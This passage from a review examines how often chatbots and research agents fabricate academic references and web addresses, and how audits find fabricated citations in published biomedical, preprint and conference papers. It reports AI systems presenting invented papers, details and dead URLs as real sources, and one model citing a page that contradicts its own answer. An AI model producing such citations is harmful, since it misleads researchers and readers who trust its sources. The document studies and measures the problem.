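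| Tool | Fabricated, all references | Fabricated, counting each reference once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 125 of 177 (71%) | 125 of 154 (81%) |
| Gemini | 97 of 153 (63%) | 63 of 88 (72%) |
| Copilot | 84 of 202 (42%) | 72 of 99 (73%) |
| Claude | 37 of 138 (27%) | 31 of 78 (40%) |
| Perplexity | 10 of 334 (3%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| OpenEvidence | none | none |

The second column is higher because the chatbots repeated real references more often than fabricated ones. The two best tools are built around search. Perplexity answers from web pages it looks up, and Ettien and colleagues suggest that OpenEvidence, a medical tool, may use the search features of existing medical collections. But Microsoft's Copilot, which grew out of the Bing search engine, fabricated 42% of its references. The study does not establish which tools searched for which answers, so the ranking is only indirect evidence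 that search helps.

A tool that looks papers up should also give different users the same papers. Ettien and colleagues estimated the chance that a given librarian would see a given real reference from each tool. It was 87% for OpenEvidence, 63% for Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 32% for Copilot, 24% for Gemini and 21% for ChatGPT. Fabrication rates rose in the same order, from OpenEvidence (lowest) to ChatGPT (highest). But models also tend to repeat papers they have memorized well, so consistency alone does not prove that a tool searched.

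Asking for more articles seems to have made some tools fabricate a larger share of their references. On teach-back, Copilot's first answers contained 30 real references and no fabricated ones, but its follow-up answers contained 46 real and 44 fabricated. Gemini went from 3 fabricated references out of 19 to 54 out of 85. Ettien and colleagues describe the rates as generally steady from one request to the next. That was true of ChatGPT, which had already fabricated 20 of its first 23 references. Copilot and Gemini may have run out of real papers from their searches or training data and started fabricating references.

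### Copying the details of a known paper

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, published by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch in April 2026, tests whether models can copy a reference correctly. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format with a labelled field for each detail. Each model had its own company's search tool. Because the prompts named real papers, the models had little opportunity to invent papers, so the test measures reference errors much more than fabrication.

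Overall 83.6% of the details were correct, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of paper:

| Model | Popular papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| All three | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

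Rao and Callison-Burch take the 27.7-point gap between popular and recent papers as a sign that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, but memory cannot explain the whole gap. GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, so it could not have memorized AI papers from 2025 or 2026, yet its accuracy fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers. The researchers attribute this drop to the time search engines take to index new papers. Part of the 27.7-point gap may therefore come from searches missing recent papers. Gemini's much smaller gap would make sense if Google's search tool covers new papers better.

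Skipping the search caused few of the errors. The models searched for 97.4% of the papers, and when GPT-5 did not, the paper was nearly always a popular one and 85% of the details were still right. The models also rarely found the wrong paper. Of the 1,372 references with at least one error, only 14 had three or more details from a different paper. Most errors therefore arose after the model had searched and, apparently, found the right paper. The most common error was omitting a detail (10.1% of all details), while 1.8% of details were invented. Rao and Callison-Burch think models often find the paper and then reconstruct its details from memory, but acknowledge that the companies' systems do not show where a detail came from.

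Even the 50.9% is generous, because the researchers counted an author list as correct if it had the right surname for the first author, which the prompt had supplied. When they required every surname to match, the share of correct author lists fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

The obvious remedy is to have software fetch the record, so that the model has less to write. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that does this through the server behind Zotero, a reference manager. When each model revised its original reference using the fetched record, the share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the details that had been right became wrong.

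In another version, the model had to find the paper's identifier and call the tool itself. This also raised GPT-5's share, from 46.1% to 69.2%, and Claude's, from 53.0% to 70.4%, but it made 4.8% of the correct details wrong. The researchers conclude that models do better when searching and revising are separate steps. But the revision method also had the advantage of looking up each paper by the web address or DOI in the test's own data. A user who doesn't already have the right identifier would probably see a smaller gain.

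The researchers also used the Zotero server to build much of their answer key, which could have inflated the improvement. To check this, they looked only at the three fields where they had compared the key with a second database, and found an even larger gain. This check is limited because the second database contained only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe an experiment by Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 received deliberately vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers. With web search, 28.2% of its references were perfect. The figure was 82.7% when the model only had to pick the paper and software exported the record unchanged from DBLP, a computer science database.

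### Web addresses that never existed

Chatbots with search often cite web addresses instead of full references, and they can invent those too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to 100 research questions. They counted an address as invented if the page did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no saved copy to show that it had once existed. By this rule, each system invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses it cited.

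Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, and the combined rate is closer to Google's because its agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the addresses. Google's agent did much worse than its models with ordinary search (4.6% and 4.8%), while OpenAI's did better than its ordinary models (5.4% to 8.8%). The high combined rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per report, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones.

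The true rates could easily be lower than the published ones. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that has since disappeared can look invented. The main count also treats failed connections as dead, but when Rao and colleagues checked in a real browser, about half of those addresses belonged to working sites. They acknowledge the gaps in the archive but still call their rates conservative lower bounds, mainly because they did not count pages that blocked their program as dead. Their browser check found that 99.7% of such pages were live, so this choice does not make the rates too low.

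But gaps in the archive cannot explain all the missing copies. Four OpenAI models with ordinary search cited about 109 dead addresses between them, and the archive had no copy of any. It had copies of about 65% of the dead pages cited by OpenAI's deep research agent. If the four models had been citing real pages that later disappeared, the archive should have had at least some of them.

### Checking links and judging references

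Models can remove most dead links from their answers if they have a way to test them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that reports whether a link works and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy of the page, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano had the same tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

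The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the proportion was similar here, the true share of dead links after checking was roughly 1.5% to 3%. A working link may still lead to the wrong paper, as many of GPT-4o's DOIs did in the study by Linardon and colleagues.

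Models did much worse when they had to judge whether a reference was real. Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, one at a time and with search switched on. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only ERNIE did better than guessing, at 56%, because it rejected nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

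It is odd that so many models did worse than chance. Random guessing would accept valid and invalid references equally often, but Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12 of the valid ones and 35 of the invalid ones. The valid references may have been unusually obscure, or the invalid ones unusually plausible. The models may also have hardly searched, as seems to have happened in the study's main test. If so, they were judging each reference by how familiar it sounded, and fabricated references usually sound familiar too. The link tool avoids this problem because it reports whether the page loaded.

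A real, correctly cited reference can still fail to support the claim it accompanies. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 54% of the cases where it searched, and that 2.6% of its answers cited a page that contradicted the answer.

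## Audits of published papers

Researchers also look for fabricated references in papers that have already appeared. What they count is different from a model's fabrication rate, because it also depends on how often authors use models and how carefully anyone checks the output:

fabricated share of published references ≈ u × f × m

Here u is the share of references that authors take from a model, f is the model's fabrication rate, and m is the share of fabrications that nobody catches before publication.

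The share of published references that are fabricated can rise even as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that authors take 2% of their references from a model, the model fabricates 40% of those, and one in ten of the fabrications is published. Then 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.0008, or 8 fabricated references in every 10,000. If a new model halves the fabrication rate to 20% but authors take 6% of their references from it, the result is 0.06 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0012, or 12 in every 10,000. If authors also trusted the better model more and missed one in five of its fabrications, the figure would be 24 in every 10,000.

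Some evidence suggests that checking is lax. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 75 of the 86 who answered a question about AI tools said they used them. Of those 75, 13 admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. Among 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, and the true rates may be worse because people tend to overstate their own diligence.

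### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the biomedical test of 26 models, also led an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. The audit covered about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that took references with an identifier, fetched the record for that identifier, and compared it with the details in the citing paper. If they disagreed and the mismatch survived several filters, the program searched for the reference in the same four databases as in the test of models. It classified a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had it, and as a reference error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else.

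Of 97.1 million references checked, 4,046 were fabricated, and they appeared in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold. News reports often give a twelvefold rise, which is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

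Most affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. A 2025 paper on a urological operation had 18 among the 30 that the program checked. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the isolated cases were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not verified an AI tool's output (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

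The program's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the researchers did not estimate how many fabrications the program missed.

The rate was flat throughout 2023 and began to climb steeply in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the lag after ChatGPT's release to publication delay, since a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to print. That can explain only part of the lag, because even with a 200-day delay, a paper submitted the day after the release would have appeared in June 2023, a year before the climb. The rest must come from the time people took to write their papers and to start using models for references.

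The researchers also allow for causes other than careless use of AI, including paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. The same two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use language models, so their involvement does not rule out AI as the source of the references. Deliberate misconduct and changes in which journals the archive indexes could also have contributed.

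### The audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a far larger number from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central articles.

Their program searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as web pages, and the program repaired badly extracted titles and searched again. That left 1.54% unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar found some of these.

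Many of the remaining references are real works that the databases lack or whose titles the software garbled. Such failures also happened before language models were in wide use, and the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as fabricated, rather than sorting the references one by one. For example, if 0.8% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.1% later (invented figures), the estimated share of fabricated references would be 0.3%.

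| Source | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 is partly a projection that assumes the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from scaling up the PubMed Central sample.

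Subtracting a baseline works only if ordinary failures stay constant. If authors started citing more real works that the databases lack, or if the databases were slow to add the newest papers, the excess would include works that exist. Still, there is good evidence that language models caused much of the rise. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had higher estimated fabrication (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The method also misses some AI errors, because a real title with invented authors counts as a match.

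PubMed Central is in both audits, so it offers a fairer comparison than the two headline totals. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means

0.0027 × 51 × 10,000 ≈ 1,380

fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The Lancet audit found 51.3 per 10,000 a few months later, about 27 times fewer. The three preprint servers therefore explain little of the gap.

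The most likely explanation is that the Lancet audit checked only references with an identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit would include a reference to one only if it carried another work's identifier. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article raised this objection and suspected that publishers or the archive had added many of the identifiers by automatic matching. The same commenter described a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine references that looked invented and had DOIs that led nowhere.

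The audit left out 28.5 million references, or about 11.5 per paper. If a little over 1% of those were fabricated in late 2025, they would account for the entire gap, but nobody has checked. The filters may also have discarded some fabricated references along with the false alarms, and Zhao and colleagues' excess may include some real works. The true number for PubMed Central therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

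Both audits date the sharp rise to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although researchers had started using models as writing aids in early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the later rise in fabricated references may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile citations automatically. If so, the rise came from an increase in u in the formula.

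They also measured how many fabricated references get past screening. Manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had a much higher share of fabricated references (2.2% by August 2025), but an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references were in manuscripts that moderators accepted. Journals seem to catch even fewer. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the suspect references remained in the published version. The share for fabricated references alone could be higher or lower, because some of the suspect references were presumably real works that reviewers had no reason to remove.

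Fabricated references were more common in papers by small teams, and authors who cited fabricated references had published less before 2023 than comparable authors. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist.

### Conference papers before and after ChatGPT

The hand-checked audits are smaller but can provide more information about individual references. Xu and colleagues ran their program on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. The program flagged 2,530 references whose titles it could not match, and 16 research assistants spent about a month looking for them.

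More than half of the flagged references (1,301) were valid, and another 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, including 136 reference errors and 603 untraceable references, meaning that nobody could find the work. Software alone would have given a count more than three times the actual number. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports a similar problem with five current checking tools, which wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 genuine references in a test set.

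ChatGPT cannot have produced some of the untraceable references. A paper at the 2022 USENIX Security conference, held before ChatGPT was released, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 systems conference, but that conference's complete proceedings contain no such paper. Another untraceable reference, to a 2018 article on detecting tampered hardware, appears in a 2024 paper, but the same group of researchers has cited it repeatedly. Xu and colleagues suspect that references like this point to internal or restricted documents.

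People and ordinary software also spread citation errors without language models. Sixteen papers cite the well-known AugMix paper under the same wrong title, probably because the "cite" button on OpenReview, a peer-review website, supplied it.

The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, averaging 0.89%, and then rose to 1.61% in 2025. These figures include reference errors as well as untraceable works. The 2025 share is 0.72 points above the earlier average, so by Zhao and colleagues' logic, a little under half of that year's affected papers are beyond what would have been expected anyway. The share did not rise in 2023 or 2024, although GPT-3.5 was fabricating references at high rates throughout that time. Authors at these conferences either rarely took references from it or caught the fabricated ones.

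Even if all 603 untraceable references had come from the 2025 papers, they would make up only about 0.11% of that year's references, well below the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. Selective conferences may have cleaner bibliographies, but the program may also have accepted fabricated references. Xu and colleagues checked 400 accepted references and found nothing wrong, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.75%, or about 16,000 references.

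Other conferences show a similar jump in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched the computing education literature since 2021 and confirmed 30 fabricated references, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The 17 came from only seven papers, so a few careless authors could have produced much of the increase. The researchers looked closely at only 464 suspicious references, so finding no earlier cases is weak evidence that there were none.

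Their definition of fabrication includes some references with real titles, which would be reference errors in most of the studies of models. Only 13 of the 30 references were to works that do not exist. The other 17 had a real title with false details, always including at least one invented author.

### What an audit cannot recover

None of these audits can establish whether a model produced a given fabrication, which model it was, or whether it had search, because a printed reference does not show where it came from. Xu and colleagues thought the references to "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in a 2025 paper looked like typical machine output, but they declined to attribute any single case to AI without direct evidence.

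An audit also cannot count the fabrications that authors removed before submitting. Denny and colleagues suspect that submitted manuscripts contain many more fabrications than published ones, because reviewers reject a large share of papers for other reasons. Stricter checks would widen that difference. Badalova and Mayr note that organisers of the 2026 ACL conference found citations to nonexistent works in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers. If the organisers kept those papers out, the published proceedings will contain fewer fabricated references even though authors and models produced just as many.

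This is why nobody can calculate a model's fabrication rate from a published count. The estimate of 0.39% for arXiv would fit a model that fabricates 20% of its references if authors took 2% of their references from it and caught none of the fabrications, or if they took 20% from it and caught nine fabrications in ten. It would also fit a model that fabricates 5% of its references if authors took 16% of theirs from it and caught half of the fabrications.
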